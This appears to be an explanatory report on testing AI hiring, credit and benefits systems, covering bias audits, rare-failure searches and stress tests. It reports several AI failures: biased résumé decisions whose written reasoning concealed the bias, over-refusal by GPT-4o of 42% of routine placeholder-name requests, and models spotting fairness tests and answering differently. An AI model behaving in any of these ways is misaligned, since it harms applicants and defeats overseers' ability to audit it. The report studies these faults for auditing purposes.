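The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. A recruiter who read these explanations would have had no reason to suspect bias, but comparing the matched résumés exposed it.

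Karvonen and Marks also traced the cause inside models whose weights they could download. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. They averaged these lists for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, and took the difference as a "race direction" u. They then reset each list v so that it sat halfway between the two groups along that direction, at the value m:

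v′ = v − (v·u − m)u

The researchers did the same for sex. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. The correction also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, where the college was historically Black in one version and mostly White in the other. The researchers had derived the direction from other texts, so this is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college.

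The Japanese study tested a remedy that doesn't require access to the models' weights. Hoffstedde and colleagues converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and had five models rate each one for two jobs under 24 names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. The effect was clearest for GPT-4o, and for Llama 3.3 it was small enough to be chance. Telling the models to ignore name and sex made no significant difference. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect, as expected, because only the name differed. This doesn't show that hiding names would protect real applicants, whose résumés contain other clues to their sex. GPT-4o also refused 42% of requests in which a placeholder had replaced the name.

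Keita and colleagues changed several details at once. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. A male version might have "Mr.", "he/him" and the phrase "technical lead", while the female version might have "Mrs.", "she/her" and "people manager". Five models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The estimates were 1.0–2.8% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

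To find the cause, the researchers took 300 résumés and swapped the names, titles and pronouns separately from the descriptions. In the recruiter role, DeepSeek's gap of 2.5% split into 1.5% for the name, title and pronouns and 1.0% for the descriptions. GPT-4o-mini had a gap of 0.6%, but a man's name, title and pronouns lowered its pay estimate by 0.4%, which could be chance, while the male descriptions raised it by 1.0%. Without this second experiment, a reader could easily have attributed GPT-4o-mini's gap to the candidate's stated gender.

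The other audit from November 2026, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), added Indian names to résumés for 14 jobs and compared surnames from officially disadvantaged castes and tribes with other surnames. It found no significant overall difference in scores or shortlisting, but some individual scores did differ. After the researchers removed two qualifications from a software résumé, one model gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 out of 100 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. A legal résumé produced a gap of the same size in favour of the disadvantaged group. The researchers picked these cases afterwards from a large number of comparisons, so gaps this large may have arisen by chance.

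### Why the direction of bias differs

The age of the model may partly explain the results. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023 and the only one to favour White names significantly. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. The researchers suggest that developers overcorrected when training their models to avoid prejudice. The dates are consistent with this explanation, but the study did not test it, and a single old model is weak evidence for a trend.

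The result also depends on what the model is asked for. DeepSeek's models gave women higher ratings in the Japanese study, but gave men higher salaries in the study by Keita and colleagues, even when only the name, title and pronouns changed. The models may respond to a salary request by predicting what people earn, which is more for men on average, and to a rating request by judging merit. Neither study tested this explanation.

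A third source of disagreement is the format. An earlier study of charitable aid reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of these applicants when ranking requests side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage, using five current models and 40,726 requests. It found no such reversal, and none of its 36 pre-planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, applicants with Black names did receive slightly higher ratings, by 0.05 on a five-point scale, about half the effect in the aid study.

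Their prompts were minimal, so this result doesn't contradict the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found with realistic ones. A matched test is good evidence only about the prompt, format and model version it used. An employer should test the exact configuration it plans to run, including its own company description.

### Wording, order and tests that a model recognises

Critics of these studies argue that the way a test presents candidates can matter as much as the candidates' group, and the evidence on order supports them. Vohra and Ravikiran had models rank four candidates and found that being listed first raised a candidate's rank by about a tenth of a place, at least as much as any effect of race or sex. Roy and colleagues found an advantage for the later position. All four of their models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two usually picked the weaker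 one when the stronger came first. Because the direction of the effect varies, testers can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment and have to rotate the positions.

The evidence on wording is more mixed. Vohra and Ravikiran rephrased their instructions twice without changing the results, whereas Karvonen and Marks found that adding a company description made a large difference. The information in a prompt seems to matter more than its phrasing, though two paraphrases are a small test. The rephrased prompts at first appeared to penalise Black names by 0.32 points, but Vohra and Ravikiran then noticed that the Black names in that part of the experiment were attached to weaker applications. On matched applications the difference was 0.01.

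Models can also detect a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave them one profile under four names, the models always ranked the four equally, and 89% of the time they described the request, unprompted, as a check for fairness or bias. They did the same when the versions differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence of how a model treats race. To disguise the test, the researchers mixed candidates of different quality and rotated the names among them. The models then described the request, unprompted, as a fairness or bias check only 2% of the time.

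A test that finds no bias may be too weak to detect it. Vohra and Ravikiran checked theirs by adding artificial penalties to the rankings. They recovered 0.48 of a 0.50 penalty, but could not reliably detect penalties of 0.10 or less. The software may also be insensitive to changes in its input. One of the models that Roy and colleagues tested shortlisted a software engineer every time, even after they deleted three required qualifications. Changing the name was unlikely to flip that decision, so a tester should first confirm that the system reacts to changes that ought to matter.

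### What else a name signals

A name can suggest class and age as well as race or sex. If software gives a lower score to a name that is common among poorer families, a tester may attribute the lower score to race when the cause is class, though the rejected applicant loses the interview either way.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested directly for class bias using Chilean surnames. Upper-class surnames there are often rare, so the study compared ten of them with ten common surnames and with ten rare ones that had no particular status. Most of the eight models clearly associated the upper-class names with prestigious schools and universities, but their decisions on matched applications hardly changed. For five models, the study found that any effect was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, a limit set in advance. Results for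 the other three were borderline or too imprecise to tell. So a model may associate a surname with high status without this changing its decisions, at least in Chile and with short invented profiles.

Age has received less attention in these studies. The Japanese names came from records of children born between 2008 and 2022, the oldest of whom turned 18 in 2026, but the résumés were for doctors and finance managers. The age mismatch probably didn't create the gap between male and female names, since both came from the same years, but it made the applications less believable. A tester can reduce the problem by matching names on birth year and using many names from different backgrounds.

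### Invented résumés and real ones

Most of these résumés are artificial in some way. Nghiem and colleagues assembled theirs from a US government database of job tasks, and nearly all the résumés in Keita and colleagues' study had "Company Name" in place of employers' names. The comparison within each pair is still fair because both versions share these oddities. But the size of the effect may not carry over to real applications, where more or fewer candidates may be close to the threshold.

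An employer can avoid this by using its own past applications as base cases. It must then look for other clues to identity, because a man's name would contradict a résumé that mentions captaining a women's rugby team. Removing every clue is hard. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites research in which nine models with downloadable weights detected demographic identity from the prose of résumés stripped of identifying details.

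Real applications can also show gaps that a change of name would miss. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) removed names and contact details from about 10,000 real applications and had nine language models score them. The lowest impact ratio between racial groups ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, depending on the model. These gaps may reflect differences in qualifications, clues to race that remained in the text, or both. The researchers work for Eightfold, whose own product had the best ratio, 0.96, so they had an interest in the result.

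*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* found the same limit with census data. Correcting the decisions that had flipped in the test raised the impact ratio substantially but not to parity, because the features the study treated as merit, such as education and weekly hours, were correlated with the protected characteristics.

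## Searching a simulation for rare failures

Selection-rate audits and matched pairs test a system mainly on ordinary cases, because most cases are ordinary. Safety engineers argue that the most harmful failures tend to occur in rare cases. Suppose one claim in 50,000 has an unusual combination of details that makes a benefits system cut off an eligible family. A test on 5,000 past claims has a 90% chance of containing no such claim, so the system will probably pass. An agency that handles a million claims a year would then cut off about 20 eligible families each year.

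Waiting for rare cases to turn up takes too long. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, put the accident rate of human drivers at about 1.5 per 100 million miles, so proving an automated car safe by road testing alone would be far too expensive. Testers can't try every input either. The datasets used in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) allow between 9.2 million and 4.13 quadrillion distinct records. At a million tests a second, testing every possible record for the largest dataset would take about 130 years.

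Engineers therefore construct the cases most likely to cause failures, or have a program search for them. An example from ordinary software suggests how much a normal set of tests can miss. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (2025) examined 164 short programs that a widely used benchmark supplies as reference solutions, each with about eight tests. It ran about 80 times as many tests, and 21 of the solutions failed. Sixteen of the failures involved boundary values, unusual inputs or slow performance, and the other five came from ambiguous instructions.

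### Boundaries and combinations

The simplest method is to test values just below, at and just above every limit. If the warehouse job requires at least 24 months' experience, the tester submits applications with 23, 24 and 25 months. If a programmer wrote "more than 24" instead of "at least 24", the system will wrongly reject the application with 24 months but handle the other two correctly. The tester also tries zero, a blank field, the largest number the form accepts, and a birthday on 29 February.

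Some failures occur only when two conditions are present together, such as a foreign certificate and a gap in employment. If an application has ten fields with four possible values each, there are more than a million combinations. Combinatorial testing chooses a small set in which every pair of values from different fields appears at least once. Any two fields have 16 pairs of values, so the set needs at least 16 applications, and in practice a few dozen. It may still miss a failure that needs three particular values together.

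### Testing without knowing the right answer

Boundary tests work when a written rule fixes the right answer. Nobody knows the right credit score for an invented borrower, a difficulty that software engineers call the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing gets round it by checking how two outputs relate to each other. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the general form. If inputs x₁ and x₂ stand in a relation Rᵢ, the outputs of the system f should stand in a relation Rₒ:

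Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

For a credit score, x₂ might be the same borrower as x₁ with a higher income, and the rule is that f(x₂) must be at least as high as f(x₁). Suppose the score is 652 at an income of $31,000 and 631 at $32,000. At least one of the scores must be wrong, though the tester can't tell which. A matched-pair test is the special case in which only the name changes and the outputs should be equal.

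Monotonicity is the rule that an output may move in only one direction as an input rises. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) presents the first automatic method for testing it on black-box models, and notes that such rules also help a lender justify a decision, because the lender can then explain a larger loan by a higher income.

Choosing the rule takes some thought. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) describes a lender that counts how many of a borrower's payments were 30–59 days late, 60–89 days late, and later still. A borrower with one of each has the record (1, 1, 1). If she puts off the most recent payment for another month, her record worsens to (0, 2, 1), yet one of the models gave her a better score. The same model passed the simpler test that an extra late payment never raises the score, so a tester who checked only that rule would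 have missed this failure.

A violation can also be a false alarm. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from earlier research on language software, implemented 36 of them, and ran 561,267 tests on three language models. The models violated the relation in 18% of tests on average. The researchers checked 937 violations by hand, and about 62% were real faults, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview from the same group. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing tool, puts the share of false alarms between 0% and 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Most came from the ambiguity of language, as when a supposed synonym changes what a sentence means. Raising the income field on a loan form carries less of this risk, though the tester also has to raise any other field that depends on income.

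Passing a monotonicity test doesn't make a score accurate or fair. A model that gave everyone a score of 600 would satisfy every monotonicity rule. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) notes that in credit scoring, the rule constrains the direction of an effect, but error rates can still differ between groups.

### Scenarios written by language models

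A scenario describes a whole situation instead of one altered field. Writing scenarios by hand is slow, so testers increasingly use language models. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. One language model wrote a room layout from a description of the robot, its task and its surroundings. A second model criticised the layout, and the first revised it. The simulator ran the robot through the room 50 times. If the robot did badly, the first model wrote similar layouts. Otherwise, it tried something new.

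The researchers compared 512 of these layouts with the same number from each of two random generators. The robot completed about four-fifths of its runs in the random rooms and fewer in the model-written ones. But the typical model-written room was, if anything, easier, since the robot usually earned a higher reward there. The extra failures came from a minority of very hard rooms, such as those with a dense cluster of obstacles around the starting point. Such rooms are useful in a search for failures, but they make the average result a poor guide to how well the robot works.

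The descriptions in the prompt mattered too. When the researchers left out the description of the surroundings, the model produced obstacles larger than the permitted maximum, and when they left out the description of the robot, it put obstacles on the robot's starting position. Testers of driving systems report similar problems. In 76% of responses in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), scenarios written by language models were described as inaccurate, with faults such as cars that reach 100 mph instantly.

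Language models also leave out cases when they write tests. In an experiment, *From What to How* (2026) found that a model from early 2025 wrote tests for confirmed and cancelled requests but consistently overlooked pending ones. A hiring system could fail on a similar pending case, such as an applicant whose reference check is still open. The model also wrote several tests that duplicated each other. *Social Physics* (2026) describes a similar lack of variety in the people that language models invent, which is a serious weakness when the search is for unusual people.

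Human review catches some of these problems. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a set of safety tests for language-model agents, two people independently rated 160 of 960 machine-expanded scenarios on realism, correct labelling and the design of the agent's tools. They agreed on whether a scenario was acceptable in 147 cases, or 92%. But reviewers can only judge the scenarios they are shown, so someone who knows the work should also list the situations that ought to appear.

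### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way for the system to fail. Engineers first used it in 2015 on ACAS X, software that tells pilots how to avoid each other when their aircraft come too close. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes the method in general terms.

A simulator keeps track of the state s, which is everything that describes the situation at one moment, such as the position and speed of each aircraft. At each step the search chooses a disturbance a, meaning something outside the software's control, such as a sensor error or a pilot's slow response. The tester also defines a set of failure states, E. For ACAS X, this was any state in which two aircraft were within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The search looks for the sequence of states and disturbances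 that has the highest probability and ends in a failure:

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E

To find it, the search program receives a reward at each step:

- 0 if the system has failed
- −α, a very large penalty, if time has run out without a failure
- log P(a), the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, at every other step

The penalty ensures that any failure scores higher than no failure. Among failures, the more likely ones score higher, because adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. A disturbance that happens half the time lowers the score by 0.7 points, and one that happens once in 2,000 times lowers it by 7.6.

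At each step of the search, the program picks a disturbance. The simulator applies it, lets the software respond, and returns the disturbance's probability and whether the system has failed. After many runs, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which adjusts its choices according to the rewards they bring, concentrates on promising sequences. The tester can speed this up by adding a hint. In a test of an automated car at a pedestrian crossing, a penalty for the distance between car and pedestrian led the program to move them closer together early in the search. The program doesn't need access to the software's code. For ACAS X, it found a variety of failures, including sequences in which pilots' responses to the instructions brought their aircraft too close.

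A benefits agency could use the same method. Suppose 1 in 20 payslips arrives a month late, and half of these arrive with the next one. The software mistakes the two payslips for a pay rise and stops the benefit. The penalty for this sequence is 3.0 + 0.7 = 3.7 points. The software also stops the benefit if a clerk adds a zero to the claimant's earnings, but that happens once in 2,000 claims and has a penalty of 7.6 points. The search would favour the payslip sequence, which is the fault the agency should fix first if both do the same harm. Disturbances can also be sudden surges in claims or changes in the economy.

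Koren and colleagues warn that the simulator needs accurate models of everyone involved, and that the search can settle on one failure and miss a more likely one.

### How often a failure happens

A search can show that a failure exists without showing how common it is. Koren and colleagues point out that no failure sequence is more likely than the most likely one, but this limits only the probability of each sequence, not their combined probability. If the most likely sequence has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and 99 others are almost as likely, the system fails nearly one time in ten. The agency needs the combined probability to decide whether the system is safe enough to use.

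To estimate the total, the tester can draw disturbances at their natural frequency and count the failures, but often there are none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n runs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. With 300 clean runs the limit is 1%, and with 30,000 it is 1 in 10,000. By the same rule, an automated car would have to cover 200 million miles without an accident to show that its accident rate was no higher than the human rate Arief and colleagues give.

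The runs must be independent and reflect natural conditions. Hodge and colleagues ran the robot 25,600 times with each method, but in only 512 rooms, so those runs are much weaker evidence about new rooms than runs in 25,600 separate rooms would be. Similarly, an agency that submits one claim 300 times learns only how the system handles that claim.

When failures do occur, their share of the runs is the natural estimate of p. Its relative standard error, meaning its typical error as a fraction of p, is:

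√[(1 − p) / (np)]

Suppose a failure occurs whenever a disturbance exceeds 4, and the disturbance follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability of failure is about 0.00003. To estimate it with a relative standard error of 10%, the tester needs about 100 failures, which takes about 3.2 million runs.

Importance sampling needs far fewer. The tester deliberately draws disturbances from a distribution q in which failures are common, and then corrects for having done so. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, give the estimate as:

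p̂ = (1/n) × sum over the failures of p(x)/q(x)

Here p(x) is how likely the disturbance x is in reality, and q(x) is how likely it was in the test. In the example, the tester can draw from a normal distribution centred at 4, so that about half the runs fail. The weight p(x)/q(x) is then e^(8 − 4x), where e is about 2.718. A failure at x = 4 counts as 0.00034 of a failure and one at x = 5 as 0.000006, while runs that don't fail count as zero. The average is still about 0.00003, but the variance of a single run, relative to p², falls from about 31,600 to 4.5. Reaching a 10% relative standard error now takes about 450 runs, roughly 7,000 times fewer than before.

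Needing so few tests depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the system also fails when the disturbance is below −3.9. The true failure rate is then about 0.00008. A normal distribution centred at 4 produces a value below −3.9 less than once in a hundred trillion draws, so the tester will still report 0.00003. Delecki and colleagues state that the estimate is unbiased as long as q gives every possible failure some chance of appearing, and this q does. But that guarantee applies to the average over an unlimited number of tests. Arief and colleagues prove that in such cases the estimate will usually be too low while the measured error looks acceptable, so the tester gets no warning.

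They recommend sampling around the most likely point in every region where failures occur, which requires finding all the regions first. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reduce the risk of missing a region by drawing a fixed share of the tests from the natural distribution and the rest from the region that a model predicts to be dangerous. Every type of failure will eventually turn up, but it may take a long time. If a tenth of the runs come from the natural distribution, a disturbance below −3.9 turns up about once in 200,000 runs.

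### Cases that could not happen

A search program looks for any input that makes the system fail, so some of the inputs it finds may be impossible. For example, hiring software might crash on an application from a 12-year-old with 20 years' experience, but no real applicant would fit that description. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks on models that use tabular data, cites a study in which up to 99% of generated records broke the rules for a feasible record.

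*TabChange* (Dahal and Kacker, 2026) measured how often a much smaller change produces an unnatural record. It changed one characteristic in existing records and checked the result against patterns mined from the same dataset. In a set of 1,000 German credit records, changing only the applicant's sex left 45% of the tested records consistent with the patterns, and changing only age left 43%. Changing race in a US census dataset and in COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records, left every altered record consistent.

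The procedure adjusts the other fields only if a statistical check finds a strong relation between them and the characteristic. The relation was weak in the credit data, so the check did not detect that more than half the records would break a pattern. A generative model that adjusted the other fields kept 85% of the records consistent after a change of sex and 79% after a change of age. However, it altered the records much more, which makes it harder to attribute a different decision to sex or age alone.

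A record can break a pattern and still be possible, though. Some of the patterns may just reflect who happened to apply, because they were learned from only 1,000 records. Automatic filters for test cases have the same problem. According to *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025), recent methods for checking test images treat an input as invalid if the system's training data contained few like it. If a filter like this were applied to benefit claims, it could throw out the rare but real ones that the search was meant to find.

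It is safer to reject only cases that are definitely impossible. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) checks generated census records against such rules, for example that nobody has a negative age or works more than 168 hours a week. A caseworker can then review the remaining failures and decide whether a real person could have such a record. Generated cases can be convincing. In *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* (2025), people told real CVs from synthetic ones correctly only 53% of the time, little better than guessing.

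### Frequencies that are wrong

An estimate of the failure rate is only as accurate as the distribution the tester assumed. In the example, if the standard deviation of the disturbance is really 1.1 instead of 1, failures are more than four times as common as the test indicates. Running more simulations would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Testers take the distribution from real data or from experts' judgement, and for rare events both are least reliable in the tail, where accuracy matters most.

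*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows that the problem also affects common cases. Suppose software recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will report 94% accuracy, while a tester who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will report 86%. At Germany's actual ratio of about three dogs to four cats, accuracy is 90.7%. Wiesbrock concludes that test cases must occur in proportion to their real frequency, and criticises combinatorial testing for ignoring this.

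The criticism is correct if the aim is to measure accuracy. However, a tester can use any mix of cases and reweight the results afterwards, as both testers in the example could have done. A combinatorial test is still useful for finding faults, because an agency that discovers the software misreads two payslips can repair it without knowing exactly how many claimants the fault would have affected.

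### People instead of physics

Critics also doubt that a method built for aircraft and cars can work for decisions about people. A driving simulator uses the laws of motion, and there are no comparable laws for who applies for a job or how a recruiter reacts to a score.

Having to model physics makes simulators less reliable than this contrast suggests. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) searched for roads on which three lane-keeping systems would leave their lane, then reran the failures in simulators not used in the search. A failure counted as confirmed only if it recurred in all five reruns. On average, 65% of the failures found in one simulator were confirmed, compared with 70% of those found by a search that used two simulators together. This difference may overstate the benefit of using two simulators, because failures from that search had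 to recur in only one other simulator, while those from single-simulator searches had to recur in two. None of the reruns used a real car. The engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) judged a simulator by its purpose, since one that is good enough for testing how a car plans its route may be useless for testing its cameras.

Test failures are easier to confirm in decision software than in self-driving cars. A simulated car's camera receives an artificial picture of a road, but a credit model receives the same form fields in a test as in real use. If a real borrower could have the test record and the score is plainly wrong, the tester has found a real failure without needing a simulator.

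The critics are right about anything that depends on how people behave. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) reviews studies in which language models answered surveys in the role of invented people. Even where the average answers were close to those of real respondents, the spread of answers and the relations between them differed. Rare failures often depend on extreme values and unusual combinations, so these errors would distort an estimate of the failure rate even if every average were right.

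Real records help here, but the tester has to count how often events happen together as well as how often each happens. Suppose 1 claimant in 100 changes address in a given month and 1 in 100 changes employer. If the two were unrelated, both would happen to 1 claimant in 10,000. But people often move for a new job. If a tenth of those who change employer also move, both happen to 1 claimant in 1,000. A simulation that treated the events as independent would then underestimate the resulting failures by a factor of ten.

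## Testing under surges, shocks and pressure

Events that happen together can also overwhelm the office that handles the cases. When a large employer closes, more people apply for loans in the same week, they differ from the usual applicants, and staff have less time to check each difficult case. The process around the scoring model may fail even though the model works as before. Zhou points out that surveys of machine-learning testing emphasize testing the data pipelines and surrounding software as well as the model.

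### Four exercises for one lender

Suppose a lender receives six applications a minute for small loans. For each one, its software fetches a credit report and bank records, computes a score, and either approves the loan, refuses it, or refers it to a team of eight reviewers if the case is borderline. The lender can simulate four kinds of trouble by running past applications through a copy of the system, without affecting any borrower.

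| Exercise | What the tester varies | What the tester records | What should block release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | Applications per minute, from the usual rate to several times that | Waiting times, time-outs, and decisions that differ from those on a quiet system | Any refusal caused only by a time-out |
| Faulty data | Missing, late, duplicated or wrongly scaled fields | Whether an alarm goes off, and how many decisions come first | Final decisions that rest on a planted fault, with no alarm |
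| New applicants | The mix of applicants, and how often each kind repays | Approvals, errors and referrals for each group | Losses or error rates above limits set in advance |
| Rushed reviewers | Cases per reviewer per hour | The share of planted errors that reviewers catch | A catch rate below the agreed minimum at the caseload expected in a surge |

A modest surge can do a lot of damage because delays grow much faster than the number of applications. In the simplest queueing model, applications arrive at random at an average rate of λ a minute, and the software can process an average of μ a minute. The chance that an application takes longer than t minutes is:

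P(T > t) = e^(−(μ − λ)t)

If the lender's software can process ten applications a minute and cancels any that takes more than one minute, about 2% time out when applications arrive at the usual rate of six a minute. This rises to 37% at nine a minute, which is still within capacity.

The damage then depends on the default decision, which the software makes when time runs out. If it refuses, the lender turns away more than a third of its applicants for a reason unrelated to them. If it approves, the lender makes loans without checking the applications. If it refers them, the reviewers receive about 200 extra cases an hour. Holding the application and retrying later is usually safer, but each retry adds to the load, so the tester should check that the system recovers once the surge ends.

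Time-outs may also affect some groups more than others. Applicants with several jobs or bank accounts need more look-ups, which take longer. The tester can compare groups' selection rates at each level of load. The tester can also run a kind of matched-pair test by submitting the same application to a quiet system and a busy one. If the decisions differ, the load caused the difference.

Faulty data is most dangerous when the software keeps running. If a bank starts sending monthly income in a field that used to hold annual income, an applicant who earns $36,000 a year appears to earn $3,000, and the software refuses her without any error message. For *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners in Europe who had worked on machine-learning systems in real use. One recalled a change to a database query that could have cost "close to millions of euros".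 The developers had deliberately not told the operations team, to save time on coordination. Errors of this kind gradually made the model less accurate without stopping the system. The company later added automatic alerts.

Another practitioner wrote checks that halt the whole pipeline when data quality falls below a threshold, so that nobody receives a report based on bad figures. For a lender, halting leaves applicants waiting, so the exercise should cover the fallback as well as the alarm. It should also include faults confined to one source. Suppose an alarm goes off when more than 5% of incomes are missing. If one credit union's feed fails and its members are 3% of applicants, the alarm won't go off, even though income data is missing for all of those members.

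Two of the practitioners tested how models would handle a change in who applies, using samples that shifted week by week to imitate the drift they had seen in deployed models. One began with a few popular regions, then extended the test to a country and later a continent. A third practitioner filtered claims by policy level, amount and disease to find the kinds the model could not handle reliably.

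A lender can simulate a change in its mix of borrowers by changing the weights of groups in its records. If nine in ten approved borrowers are salaried and the rest are self-employed, and 4% of the salaried and 10% of the self-employed default, the overall default rate is 4.6%. If the salaried share falls to six in ten, the rate rises to 6.4%. This calculation assumes that each group keeps repaying as before, which may not be true in a crisis.

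US unemployment rose from under 4% in February 2020 to nearly 15% in April, but the share of credit-card debt in arrears fell as Congress sent households money and lenders let many borrowers postpone payments. Models that had learned from earlier recessions that defaults follow job losses predicted heavy losses, and the largest US banks set aside tens of billions of dollars in the first half of the year. They released much of it the following year. Overestimating losses was the safer error for a bank's finances, but a lender that used the same forecasts to decide on applications would have refused people who could repay. The law also required lenders to report many postponed loans as up to date, so a clean payment record became weaker evidence that a borrower could repay. A stress test should therefore vary both who applies and how their records relate to repayment.

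The reviewers need a separate test. At six minutes a case, eight reviewers can handle 80 cases an hour. If they receive 200 an hour during the surge, they have at most 2.4 minutes for each. The lender can plant cases in which it knows the recommendation is wrong and measure how many the reviewers catch. Counting finished cases would not reveal a problem, because a reviewer who accepts every recommendation finishes fastest. Suppose the reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors at the normal pace and 22 of 50 at the surge pace. The lender then knows that it can't rely on them to correct the software during a surge, and that it needs more staff, fewer referrals or a longer queue.

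Shome and colleagues list 23 changes that practitioners make when they turn a prototype into a working product, and none involves testing how many cases human staff can handle. The interviews were about engineering, so other parts of these organisations may run such tests. The study shows that some engineers rehearse shifts and data faults, but with only 13 participants it cannot show how many do. The practitioners also found it hard to test models properly on artificial data because it does not reproduce the scale and patterns of real data, which is a reason to replay past applications where privacy rules allow it.

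### Scenario analysis and reverse stress tests

Banks have long tested how their finances would hold up in a crisis. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, three US regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), described several methods for such tests in their *Supervisory Guidance on Stress Testing for Banking Organizations* (2012). The guidance applied to banks with more than $10 billion in assets.

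In scenario analysis, a bank chooses an event and works out its effects. According to the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel's summary, *Regulators Issue Final Guidance Regarding Stress Testing* (2012), the scenario may be historical or hypothetical but should reflect the bank's own activities and risks. Some commenters on the draft guidance wanted common models or benchmarks so that regulators could compare banks. The agencies refused because a standard test might not cover the risks that matter at a given bank. An outsider therefore can't easily tell whether a bank passed because it was sound or because it chose an easy scenario.

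The lender might test a scenario in which a large local employer closes. Applications rise by 40%, the share of applicants with salaries falls, and the payroll company that confirms incomes responds slowly. Testing these changes together can reveal failures that testing them separately would miss, such as a surge in referrals made up mostly of unfamiliar cases.

Sensitivity analysis changes one assumption at a time to find out which ones matter most. In 2013 the Federal Reserve warned that the relation between the economy and a bank's losses could be very different in a stress scenario than in the past. It expected large banks to use other kinds of analysis as well as comparisons with past results, and mentioned sensitivity analysis as one tool some of them used.

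A reverse stress test starts from a result that the organisation could not accept and works back to the events that would cause it. Suppose the lender's software refuses applications that time out, and the managers decide that 1,000 such refusals in a ten-hour day would be intolerable. The expected number is:

600 × λ × e^(−(μ − λ))

At the usual rate of six applications a minute, the result is 66. It reaches 1,000 at about 8.4 applications a minute, 40% more than usual. It also reaches 1,000 at the usual rate if a slow credit bureau cuts the software's capacity from 10 applications a minute to about 7.3. A team that tested only surges would have missed this second cause. Managers who know both causes can see that adding servers won't help if the bureau is slow, whereas replacing the automatic refusal with a queue would prevent the wrongful refusals in either case.

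Working backwards in this way does not require the managers to guess how likely a crisis is, which helps when there are few past crises to learn from. But it can only find routes that someone has included in the model. An automated search of a simulator can look for other routes.

The bank regulators designed their tests to protect a bank's financial condition. A bank could pass by refusing more borrowers as soon as conditions worsened, even if many of them would have repaid. A lender that wants to protect applicants has to treat wrongful refusals and long waits as unacceptable results, along with financial losses.

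### What US supervisors ask of models

A 2011 letter known as SR 11-7 was the main US text on testing bank models for 15 years. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they consider most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In the bulletin announcing the change, the OCC (2026) also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

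Under the new guidance, testing may include out-of-sample tests, which use cases the model did not learn from, and out-of-time tests, which use cases from another period. It may also compare alternative assumptions and examine data quality. After release, banks should monitor whether a model still performs as expected when clients, products or markets change. The agencies also ask banks to consider the effects of several models depending on the same data or assumptions, since one fault could then affect them all. In an emergency, a bank may use a model before validating it, but should then consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

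The guidance does not mention stress tests and probably would not cover much of the lender's process. The agencies exclude fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, and "refuse after one minute" is such a rule. They also define model risk by its financial consequences, so wrongly refusing a borrower counts as model risk only if it costs the bank money. The guidance sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law.

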